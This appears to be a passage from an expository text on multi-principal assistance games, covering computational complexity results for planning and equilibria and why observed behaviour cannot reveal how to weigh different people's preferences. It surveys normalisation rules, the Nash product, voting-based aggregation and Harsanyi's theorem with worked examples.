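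Ordinary equilibria are easy to find here. In one, the sender presses at random while the receiver chooses X 60% of the time after left and 40% after right. A belief-based equilibrium also exists if the receiver may draw any conclusion from an unexpected press. In it, every sender presses left and the receiver chooses X 20% of the time. If he saw a press on the right, he would infer that it came from a plus sender and choose Y.

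This example is not an assistance game, because the receiver gains when the sender is disappointed, whereas an assistant's reward includes the sender's. In a multi-principal assistance game, no human's reward depends on another human's type either. Ana's equilibria have been belief-based at every price so far. These results do not settle whether every assistance game with several humans has a belief-based equilibrium.

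### Very patient players

Finally, some games have a value for every discount factor, but that value does not converge as the players become more patient. Multiplying the total reward by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average per step, which makes values comparable across discount factors. In a zero-sum game with finitely many visible states and actions, this average value converges as γ approaches 1. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, credits this result to Bewley and Kohlberg in 1976. Mertens and Neyman strengthened it in 1981 by showing that one strategy can be nearly optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

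Mertens conjectured that the value also converges when the players receive only signals about the state. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2016) refuted this with a game of seven states in which each player has two actions. The players receive public signals, see each other's actions and their payoffs, and move in turn, but the discounted value fails to converge. The paper also shows that the average value over n steps fails to converge as n grows. The same game refutes a second conjecture of Mertens, that a player who knows more than his opponent can secure the limit of the n-step values in the long run.

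Ziliotto's game has a hidden state that changes during play, so it belongs to a wider class than games with fixed private types and public actions. It also doesn't rule out equilibria at a fixed discount factor. It shows only that, in the wider class, the solution for infinitely patient players can't always be used for players who are patient but not infinitely so.

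## How much harder the computation becomes

A proof that a solution exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows, in the worst case, as their descriptions get longer. For these models, the description is a set of tables listing every transition probability, observation probability and reward. To compare planning problems, theorists turn them into yes-or-no questions: given the tables, a number of steps T and a threshold K, is there a policy whose expected total reward over T steps is at least K? Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

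A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

### One planner, then a team

The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the threshold question is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues state both results for T smaller than the number of states and use the same limit for teams.

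A POMDP is harder to solve than an MDP because the planner's choice can depend on everything it has observed. With two actions and two observations, Garrido-Merchán counts 1,048,576 possible histories of ten steps. The planner can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for each, since its choice after one history doesn't restrict its choice after another. This takes a very long time but little memory.

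In a Dec-POMDP, the planner can't choose actions for each branch independently. A rescuer who hears "left" must act the same way whether his partner has heard "left" or "right", because he can't tell which. The planner therefore has to compare whole policies. For a single agent with two actions and two observations, the number of deterministic policies for ten steps has over 105,000 digits.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can verify in polynomial time when given the right solution. NEXP allows exponential time instead, so the solution itself may be exponentially long. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the threshold question for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. It belongs to NEXP because the solution is a joint policy, which a computer can write down and evaluate in exponential time.

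The proof that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard translates a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of tile can fill a square grid of a given size, under rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other. A short description can specify a huge grid, since ten binary digits per coordinate are enough for 1,024 × 1,024 squares, or more than a million.

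In the first version that Bernstein and colleagues published, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. For the grid above, this takes 40 steps. Each agent then names a tile for its square. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the two tiles must obey the rules. The team's reward is −1 for any violation and 0 otherwise. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a violation only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Their best expected reward is therefore 0 if such a tiling exists and negative if it doesn't.

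The proof relies on private observations that arrive during the game, because an agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that fit each other without having a tiling. The state records only how the two squares are related, not which squares they are, so the game's tables stay small.

P and NEXP are known to be different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán points out that an efficient translation of every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size would make PSPACE and NEXP equal, which most theorists doubt. If they are right, the coordinator's problem has to be exponentially large in general.

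### Players who get in the way

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* studies two questions about POSGs, in which each agent has its own reward. The first is whether the agents have policies that give every one of them a positive expected total reward. With two or more agents this is NEXP-complete, just like the question for a Dec-POMDP. A computer can again guess everyone's policy, then check several totals instead of one. Different rewards alone don't raise the complexity class here, because a single planner still chooses for everyone. In the same way, a coordinator could look for a plan that benefits both Ana and Ben without considering whether Ana would follow it.

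The second question is about two teams of equal size. It is whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does. If each team has at least two members, the problem is complete for the class NEXP^NP. This class contains the problems that a NEXP machine can solve if it can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step, even an exponentially long one. NEXP^NP contains NEXP, but nobody has proved that it is strictly larger.

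Goldsmith and Mundhenk's algorithm guesses the first team's policies, then unfolds the game so that each state contains the whole history that led to it. The unfolded game is exponentially larger, but its players no longer need memory, because whatever they would have remembered is part of what they currently see. The algorithm then asks the oracle whether the second team can leave some member of the first team without a positive reward. This is an NP question about the unfolded game, because second-team policies that do this are easy to check once found.

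The hardness proof uses a tiling puzzle with an opponent. The puzzle is to decide whether a grid with 2^k squares on each side has a valid tiling whose last row could not be the first row of any valid tiling of a second grid of the same size. In the game, two players must follow a common tiling of the first grid, while two opponents try to continue it through the second. The first team's expected total reward is 0 if the opponents succeed and positive if they can't.

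Each team again needs two members, because a lone player would see both squares and could invent tiles that fit. Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore left open how hard the question is for one player against one, or one against many. They also found that the difference between planning for one agent and for a team disappears if agents may react only to their latest observation. Their first question is then NP-complete for both one agent and a team, so much of the extra difficulty comes from private memories.

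The second team in this question will do anything to spoil the first team's plan, even at its own expense, whereas Ana presses the button when her wish is weak because she gains from it, and Ben's loss is a side effect. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, studied opponents who look after themselves. In that problem, the first team's policies must give its members a positive expected reward against at least one response by the second team, and against every response that also gives the second team's members a positive expected reward.

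This question is also NEXP^NP-complete, even with one player on each side. In Allen's proof, the two players name tiles for separate squares, and both do badly if the tiles don't fit. The second player wants a positive reward, so it has to give consistent answers and can serve as the check that a second team member provided before.

Allen's question is closer to an assistance game, but it still requires only that people come out ahead, whereas an equilibrium requires each of them to do as well as possible. Allen also conjectures that Goldsmith and Mundhenk's question is only NEXP-complete if everybody has the same observations and the first team has one player.

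### Searching for an equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the hard part is finding one. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, which a network of paths can illustrate. In a huge network of one-way paths where every point has at most one way in and one way out, a path that starts at a known point must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially many steps. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in PPAD, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

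Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, even if each player moves only once. With three or more players, an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, so a computer can't always write it down exactly. Finding policies where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching is still a PPAD problem, but those policies may be far from any true equilibrium. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that computing a true equilibrium to a given accuracy is complete for the class FIXP, which appears to be much harder.

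Comparing two settings in which nothing is hidden from the players shows how much harder disagreement alone makes the computation. If the players all see the state and share a payoff, their problem is an MDP in which each action is a combination of the players' individual actions. A computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the tables that list the transition probabilities and payoffs. If the payoffs differ, *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that finding an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the state is PPAD-complete. The problem is PPAD-hard because it includes games with a single state and γ = 0, in which each player effectively moves once, and finding a Nash equilibrium of such games is already PPAD-hard.

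A computation that is polynomial in the length of the tables can still be large, because the tables themselves can be large. Garrido-Merchán counts 9,765,625 joint actions for ten players with five actions each, and the tables need an entry for each joint action in every state.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker solution concept, in which a random device recommends an action to each player and nobody expects to gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. In one-move games, a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time. The same is true in games with several states if the recommendations may depend on the time step as well as the state, because the computer can work backwards from a last step. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard if the recommendations may depend only on the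 state. The result is for equilibria in which nobody expects to gain more than a small constant by opting out, whichever state the game starts in.

Their result holds even for two players who take turns. When only one player's action matters in each state, there is nothing to correlate, so the weaker equilibrium is no easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. It was unclear whether the problem would become easier if one player controlled all state changes while both affected the rewards. In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that it remains PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player.

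Farina and colleagues build a game that encodes a logic circuit. Each value in the circuit has its own state, controlled by one player. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and so copies it. The controller's action barely affects its immediate reward, so it chooses based on later payoffs, which are set to make it pick the output the circuit requires. Any equilibrium therefore contains a solution to a circuit problem already known to be PPAD-complete.

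The assistant in a multi-principal assistance game can act as the controller in Farina and colleagues' game. Let r_C be the controller's reward and r_R the other player's. Suppose one human is the other player, and a second human makes no choices and receives r_C − r_R. The assistant maximises the sum of the two humans' rewards, which is r_C, the controller's reward. The problem is therefore PPAD-hard even if only one human acts, only the assistant changes the state, and nobody has private information.

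### Planning without a last step

The planning questions so far have had a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, the threshold question for a POMDP is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Garrido-Merchán and Allen both credit this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon in 2003. A planner may keep reaching new beliefs forever, so it may never finish examining them. Without discounting, even finding a policy within a small margin of the best is undecidable. Infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs have the same problem, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

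Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards in the distant future count for very little. Daskalakis and colleagues note that stopping a stochastic game after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps loses at most ε, if rewards are at most 1 in size and values are weighted averages per step. The same calculation applies to a POMDP. For an error of 0.01, it gives about 46 steps if γ = 0.9 and about 460 if γ = 0.99. A planner with two actions and two observations would still face about 5 × 10²⁷ histories of 46 steps. If the best value exactly equals the threshold, approximations may never be enough to determine whether the threshold is reached.

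The single-human assistance game avoids this undecidability when there are finitely many types, even though it reduces to a POMDP. The coordinator doesn't need to randomise, so each human action only rules out types, and the belief is always the prior restricted to the types that remain. With six recipes there are at most 2⁶ − 1 = 63 such beliefs, if the initial state gives no information about the recipe. The coordinator's problem is therefore an MDP with at most 63 times as many states as the original world, and a computer can solve it exactly even if the game never ends.

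When several humans share a payoff, the list of possible beliefs is also finite. Three humans with five types each leave at most 31³ = 29,791 combinations of remaining types. But when payoffs diverge, the players may have to randomise. If Ana never randomised, the assistant's probability that her wish is strong could only be 0, 0.3 or 1. In the informative equilibrium at a price of 0.5, that probability is 1/3 after a press, so a method for finding equilibria has to allow for every belief between 0 and 1. The list also becomes infinite if a single human makes random mistakes, because each action then shifts the belief without ruling out any type.

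### Which results apply to assistance games

If a narrow class of games is hard, then so is any wider class that contains it, but a hard class can contain easier ones. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified subclasses of Dec-POMDPs whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. In the easiest subclass, agents don't affect one another's states or observations and the team reward is a sum of separate rewards, so each agent faces its own MDP.

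Assistance games are also a subclass. In the tiling proof, the agents receive private observations throughout the game, while in an assistance game each human learns her type at the start and everything afterwards is public. This puts the threshold question for one human in PSPACE, if T is smaller than the number of states and the tables list every type. Each decision rule is then short enough to write down, so a computer can try the rules one at a time and explore the public histories branch by branch, reusing its memory as it would for a POMDP. The same argument works for several humans with a shared payoff, so their game isn't NEXP-hard unless PSPACE equals NEXP.

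Planning for one human is still NP-hard. Suppose she can press one of k buttons without penalty before the assistant acts, and each type of human likes some of the assistant's actions and not others. The coordinator should assign an action to each button so that as many types as possible like at least one of the k actions. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat assistance games in a similar way, as submodular maximisation, in which each choice adds no more than it would have added earlier. Their 1 − 1/e limit is typical of such problems.

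Two humans with a shared payoff can face an NP-hard problem even without an assistant. Suppose each of the two sisters privately learns a randomly chosen region on a map and then names one of three colours. They succeed if they name the same colour when their regions are the same and different colours when their regions are neighbours. They can be certain of success only if three colours are enough to colour the whole map so that no neighbouring regions match, and deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete.

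This is the tiling puzzle again, except that the tables list every region. If the sisters' types were squares in a huge grid, the tables would be exponentially longer than the original puzzle, and the proof of NEXP-hardness would fail. The proof would work if the game described types compactly, for instance by 20 yes-or-no preferences instead of a list of about a million types. The PSPACE bound is therefore little practical help for a game like *AssistanceZero*'s, which has around 10^400 possible reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes planning over beliefs as too slow to use during an interaction, even when there is only one human and the planner uses Malik and colleagues' faster method.

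With divergent payoffs, the first-best value V* comes from a shared-payoff problem, so deciding whether it reaches K is also NP-hard and in PSPACE. Fickinger and colleagues defined the multi-principal game without giving the complexity of finding its equilibria, and nobody seems to have published a classification since. Some bounds follow from the results above. Any ordinary game becomes a multi-principal assistance game if its players are the humans and the assistant has only one action. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, even if all the types are known.

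Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff. Deciding whether some equilibrium without randomisation reaches a given level of welfare is in NEXP, because a computer can guess everyone's policy, write it out for every public history, and check whether anyone could gain by changing theirs. This is only an upper bound, and the problem may be much easier.

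| Problem | What the computer must find or decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Is some policy worth at least K? | P-complete |
| POMDP | Is some policy worth at least K? | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Is some joint policy worth at least K? | NEXP-complete |
| POSG, two teams of at least two | Can one team be sure of a positive reward? | NEXP^NP-complete |
| Stochastic game with a visible state | An approximate equilibrium that depends only on the state | PPAD-complete |
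| Assistance game with a shared payoff and listed types | Is some joint policy worth at least K? | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Multi-principal assistance game | An equilibrium | PPAD-hard, exact class apparently unknown |

The planning questions in the table assume fewer steps than states.

### When interests are exactly opposed

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, avoid several of these difficulties because all their equilibria have the same value. Garrido-Merchán cites Koller and Megiddo's result that a computer can solve such a game in time polynomial in the size of its tree, as long as the players forget nothing. However, the tree may be exponentially large.

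Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and colleagues developed algorithms for zero-sum games that continue indefinitely with discounting. In their one-sided games, the better informed player knows the state and everything the less informed player has observed, while the less informed player has only partial observations. The value of the game is then a convex function of the less informed player's belief, as in a POMDP. Repeated updates also shrink the error, so an algorithm can compute upper and lower bounds on the value and tighten them. Horák and Bošanský later obtained similar results for games in which both players have private information, provided each can work out what the other believes.

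An assistance game can take the one-sided form, for example if Ben always has the same type as Ana, can't act, and loses two units of reward for every unit she gains. The sum of their rewards is then minus Ana's reward, so the assistant is her exact opponent and has less information than she does. If Ben lost only one unit for each of hers, the sum would always be 0 and every action would be equally good for the assistant. In the original game with the button, X maximizes the sum when Ana's wish is strong and Y maximizes it when her wish is weak, but Ana wants X in both cases. Her interests and the assistant's partly agree, so the zero-sum algorithms don't apply.

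## Why behaviour does not reveal whose preferences are stronger

Suppose computation is unlimited and nobody tries to mislead anyone. Each human pursues her own reward, and the assistant can watch them for any length of time before looking for the plan with the largest sum of rewards. To add Ana's reward to Ben's, it needs to know how much a unit of hers is worth in units of his. The examples so far have provided this exchange rate by writing everyone's rewards on one scale, but the assistant can't learn it from people's choices.

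### One behaviour, many scales

Human i chooses her policy to maximise J_i(π), her expected total reward. Multiplying R_i by a positive constant c multiplies every total by c, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy either, because it raises all the totals equally. As long as everybody else's behaviour stays fixed, a human with reward R_i therefore acts just like one with reward 1,000·R_i. When two types take each action with the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, so more observation doesn't help to tell them apart.

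People sometimes choose badly, and how often they do so carries information. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β_i Q_i(a)), where Q_i(a) is the action's value to her and β_i measures how reliably she picks the best one. For any two actions a and a′,

ln[P(a) / P(a′)] = β_i × (Q_i(a) − Q_i(a′))

An assistant that sees enough choices can estimate the left-hand side to any precision. But multiplying R_i by c also multiplies Q_i by c, and dividing β_i by c then restores the original probabilities. Only the product β_i·R_i affects behaviour, and adding a constant to it changes nothing. If someone takes coffee over tea 73% of the time, β_i times the strength of her preference is about 1. The assistant cannot tell from her choices whether she prefers coffee by 1 unit and chooses with β_i = 1, or prefers it by 0.1 and chooses more reliably, with β_i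 = 10.

With one human, assuming the wrong β does no harm once the assistant has learned her reward up to scale. If her true β is 5 and the assistant assumes 1, it learns 5R instead of her true reward R, and both rank all policies in the same order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner using the Boltzmann model can get β wrong and still recover the correct order of policies, and that no other error about the human's behaviour allows this.

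With one human, the scale of her reward can matter while the assistant is uncertain about what she wants. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be a coffee drinker or a tea drinker, and it must bring one drink now. If a tea drinker's reward for getting tea were ten times a coffee drinker's reward for getting coffee, the assistant should bring tea. This comparison is between two hypotheses about the same person, so it stops mattering once the assistant learns which is true. With two people, the assistant can know exactly what each wants and still not know whose wish should prevail.

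### What reward learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the reward function could be learned from unlimited data of different kinds. A perfectly rational human's policy reveals only which actions are best in each state, so any reward function that makes the same actions best remains possible.

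A Boltzmann-rational human reveals much more, but two kinds of change to her reward remain undetectable. One adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, for some function Φ of the state. Over a whole plan these additions cancel except at the start, so they don't affect which plan is better. The other moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. The theorem takes β as given; without that assumption, rescaling her reward would also be undetectable.

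Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons between two courses of events reveal more than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how close the two are in value. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Choices between lotteries can also show how close options are in value, without any errors. If someone is indifferent between her second choice for certain and a lottery that gives her favourite with probability 2/3 and her least favourite otherwise, her second choice lies two-thirds of the way up the scale from her least favourite to her favourite, but the length of that scale remains unknown.

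Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a related model in which the agent gets a bonus for randomising, with weight λ. A larger λ makes behaviour more random, so λ plays the part of 1/β. They prove that for any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v its value:

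f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 10 are the values v(s), which an observer can choose freely. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant.

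This result assumes that the observer knows λ. Doubling both λ and v in the formula doubles f and leaves π unchanged. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Kareem Amin and others on agents who don't randomise. Even with a suitable choice of environments, that work recovers the reward only up to a shift and a scaling. Few users of the result would mind this ambiguity when there is only one agent.

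### A day trip for two

Fickinger and colleagues give a pair of reward functions that shows what the missing scale does to a sum. Suppose an assistant is booking a day trip for Eva and Finn, and multiply Finn's rewards by a positive number k:

| | Lake | Park | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Finn | 0 | 0.4k | 0.6k |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.4k | 0.6k |

If k = 1, the park is best, with 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. The museum is better than the park when 0.6k > 0.4 + 0.4k, which means k > 2. The lake is better than the park when 0.6 > 0.4 + 0.4k, which means k < 1/2. So any of the three trips can be best, depending on k, and Finn would behave the same way in every case.

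When Finn chooses noisily, with k = 3 and β = 1, he picks the museum 58% of the time, the park 32% and the lake 10%. With k = 1 and β = 3, the percentages are exactly the same, but the assistant should book the museum in the first case and the park in the second. The assistant can infer from the percentages that the park's value to Finn is two-thirds of the way from the lake's to the museum's, but not whether he cares three times as much as Eva or just chooses more carefully.

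If both always choose their favourite, the assistant learns even less. It sees Eva choose the lake and Finn choose the museum, but neither ever chooses the park. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general result for a game in which humans repeatedly choose among fixed options and the robot then takes over. The robot loses nothing by copying a single, perfectly reliable human, but with several, there are rewards for which its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For Eva and Finn, a robot that always booked the lake or the museum would lose 0.2 a day compared with the park. Guessing the park is no safer, because another pair with rewards (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) would make the same choices as Eva and Finn, and for that pair the park is the worst trip.

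### Putting everyone on an equal footing

One response is to rescale everybody's rewards by a common rule. For the repeated game, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each human's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over all the options. This rule needs a second convention, such as setting everyone's worst option to 0, because the zero point cannot be inferred from choices either. Without it, Eva's rewards could also be about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17, which add up to 1 but lie half as far apart.

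Range normalisation instead sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Suppose Eva's rewards are 1 for the lake, 0.2 for the park and 0 for the museum, while Finn's are 0, 0.9 and 1. These rewards are already on that scale, so the park wins with a total of 1.1, against 1 each for the lake and the museum. Unit-sum normalisation divides each person's rewards by their sum, which is 1.2 for Eva and 1.9 for Finn. The lake then wins with 0.83, against 0.64 for the park and 0.53 for the museum. The unit-sum rule gives Finn less weight because he likes more of the options, and it's hard to see why an assistant should count that against him.

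Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed range normalisation followed by a plain sum in 1999, under the name relative utilitarianism, and derived it from a set of axioms. Its weakness is that it depends on each person's highest and lowest utilities. Suppose the list also includes a rough boat trip, worth 0 to Eva and −1.2 to Finn in the original profile with k = 1. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches Finn's range from 0.6 to 1.8 and so cuts his weight to a third of what it was. The lake now scores 1.67, the park 1.56 and the museum 1, so the choice moves from the park to the lake. Dhillon and Mertens's axioms allow this because they require the choice to stay the same when an option is added only if everyone regards that option as equivalent to some lottery over the others.

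Variance normalisation divides each person's rewards by their standard deviation over the options, which makes it less sensitive to a single extreme. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended it in 2020, arguing that it gives everyone an equal say. Suppose there are 100 options, and one person assigns a reward of 1 to a single option and 0 to the rest. Her rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Someone who assigns 1 to half the options and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the rule gives the first person about five times as much weight per unit of reward. The rule also requires deciding how to count options, because listing the same trip twice changes the standard deviation.

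All three rules treat people as having equal stakes in the decision, in some sense of "equal". If the trip is a whim for Eva but Finn has looked forward to it for a year, the rules remove the difference that the sum was supposed to reflect.

### Borrowing a scale

Another approach is to find something that is worth the same to everybody and measure the rest against it. The earlier game with Ana's button did this implicitly. Ana's rewards with a strong wish are exactly four times her rewards with a weak one, so when pressing the button doesn't lower her reward, the two types rank all outcomes identically and have the same best responses. They differ when a press lowers her reward by 1.5 because the model subtracts the same amount for both types. If a press lowered weak Ana's reward by only 0.375, a quarter of strong Ana's 1.5, the two types would again behave identically.

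An extra euro means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so money, the obvious candidate for such a benchmark, does not measure their preferences on the same scale. Fickinger and colleagues make the same objection to voting schemes in which people pay to show how much they care. Time or effort may be fairer, but an hour matters more to someone with three jobs, so whoever picks the benchmark still decides whose sacrifices count as large.

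Assuming the same β for everyone also imposes a scale, this time based on how reliably each person chooses. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both Eva and Finn will infer from Finn's choices (58% museum, 32% park, 10% lake) that his rewards are 1.8, 1.2 and 0, and will book the museum. If he really has k = 1 and β = 3, the assistant has tripled the weight of his preferences because he chooses more consistently than it assumed. Fickinger and colleagues use a single β for all the humans in their model of noisy choice, as do many methods that learn from large groups.

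A more cautious assistant could put a prior on the scales and average over it, but the result would depend on whose rewards it held fixed. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 1/4 or 4. If it holds Eva's rewards fixed and multiplies Finn's by k, the average of k is 2.125, and the expected sums are 0.6 for the lake, 1.25 for the park and 1.275 for the museum, so the museum wins. If it instead holds Finn's rewards fixed and multiplies Eva's by 1/k, the average of 1/k is also 2.125, but now the lake wins with 1.275. So besides a prior on the ratio, the assistant needs to decide what the units are in each case, which was the original problem.

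Observations also do not replace the prior. Suppose the assistant's priors for the logarithm of Finn's scale and the logarithm of his β are independent bell curves with the same width. If his choices are three times as consistent as the assistant expected, its median estimates of his scale and β each rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The assistant learns the factor of 3 from his choices but divides it between scale and β according to its prior.

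### Rules that need no exchange rate

Some rules give the same answer for every positive k. One is the Nash product, which multiplies people's rewards instead of adding them. For Eva and Finn, the product is 0.16k for the park and 0 for the lake and the museum, so the rule always picks the park. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the Nash product to the total rewards from a policy and checks the product against a list of axioms. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses it as the main example of a welfare function for rewards learned from several parties' comparisons.

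The product avoids comparing units but requires choosing a zero point for each person's rewards. Adding 1 to all of Finn's rewards with k = 1 changes none of his preferences, but the products become 0.6 for the lake, 0.56 for the park and 0 for the museum, so the lake wins. John Nash, who introduced the product for bargaining problems, measured each person's gains relative to what would happen if the parties failed to agree. An assistant could use what would happen without its help as the zero point, but this favours people who would do well anyway.

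*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* describes its method as separating the statistical problem of learning preferences from the normative choice of a welfare function. This separation is incomplete when the welfare function is a plain sum, because the learned rewards already reflect a decision about scale before they are added.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to summing people's rewards because doubling one person's reward can change the chosen policy without changing what that person would do. They propose voting rules instead, such as the Borda count, in which a voter gives each option one point for every option she ranks below it. If two people rank three trips in opposite orders, all three trips tie. Alamdari and colleagues apply the count to policies instead of trips, and measure the share of all possible policies, including randomised ones, that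 a person likes less than a given policy.

For Eva and Finn, the possible policies are the lotteries over the three trips. Each of them prefers the park to two-thirds of these lotteries, so the park scores 4/3 in total. Eva prefers the lake to every other lottery and Finn prefers it to none, so it scores 1, as does the museum. The park therefore wins whatever the values of k and the zero points. But the shares depend on how the modeller lists the options. If the museum has two entrances and the model treats them as two trips, the park's share rises to 8/9 for Eva and falls to 4/9 for Finn. The park's total stays the same in this example, but Eva now appears keener on the park and Finn less keen, only because the museum was listed twice.

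These rules also ignore strength of preference by design. If Finn really cares three times as much as Eva, the museum has the largest sum, but neither rule selects it.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

The best-known argument for adding people's utilities is a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

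The proof starts from the requirement that two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must be equally good for society. Society's expected utility is therefore some function F of the individual ones, u_1 to u_N. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give her, and society's is the average of its expected utilities under the two. So F applied to the averaged individual utilities equals the average of F's values for the two lotteries. The same holds for a biased coin, with weighted averages. Only a function of the form w_1u_1 + … + w_Nu_N + constant has this property. If society must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

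The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Finn's utility is multiplied by k and his weight is divided by k, society's ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utility. Each of the three trips is best for some pair of positive weights. Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that Harsanyi's result therefore falls short of utilitarianism. Its utilities represent people's choices between lotteries, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure well-being.

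In 1967, Peter Diamond attacked a different assumption, that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. If an assistant has one ticket, and Eva and another person want it equally, the weighted sum rates giving it to Eva as highly as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and they would reject Diamond's target assumption.

Even if Eva and Finn agree on how to weight their preferences, the assistant may not have an ordinary reward function. If Eva discounts the future by 0.9 per step and Finn by 0.5, weights that are equal now give Eva's rewards 95% of the total weight after five steps. An assistant that goes back to equal weights at that point will abandon its own plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves an impossibility theorem for aggregating preferences over time and concludes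 that the combined reward has to depend on history. The assistance games described here avoid this by giving everyone the same discount factor γ.

Sceptics about comparison often follow Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle a dispute between two people about whose satisfaction was greater. He thought that treating their capacities as equal was an ethical assumption rather than a finding. Harsanyi replied that we make such comparisons all the time, by imagining ourselves in another person's place with that person's tastes. He thought this reasonable because human psychology follows the same basic laws in everyone, so we should expect two people who are alike in all relevant respects to feel alike. This gives some reason to reject k = 1,000, but much less help in choosing between k = 1 and k = 3.

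Sen argued that we can compare people's gains and losses roughly even when we can't compare them exactly. For example, we can be sure that Nero gained less from burning Rome than everyone else lost, without having a common unit for the two. For the day trip, it is enough to know that k lies between 1/2 and 2, because the park has the largest sum throughout that range. Sen's reply is the most useful one for an assistant, which can check how much the scales would have to change before its choice did. If a small change would be enough, the assistant has a reason to ask somebody with the authority to decide.

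In 2003, Christian List accepted that behaviour doesn't determine whose preferences are stronger, but argued that we can settle the question without being arbitrary, by giving certain states of affairs a fixed moral significance or by tying utility to something observable. The normalisations and benchmarks above do one or the other.

### Learning from many people's comparisons

Distortion measures how much welfare a method loses by relying on people's choices instead of their utilities. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. This ratio can be infinite unless people's utilities are normalised in some way. Under the unit-sum assumption, which says that each person's utilities sum to one, Fickinger and colleagues designed a procedure that elicits each human's full ranking of M options and keeps the distortion within a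 constant multiple of √(M log M).

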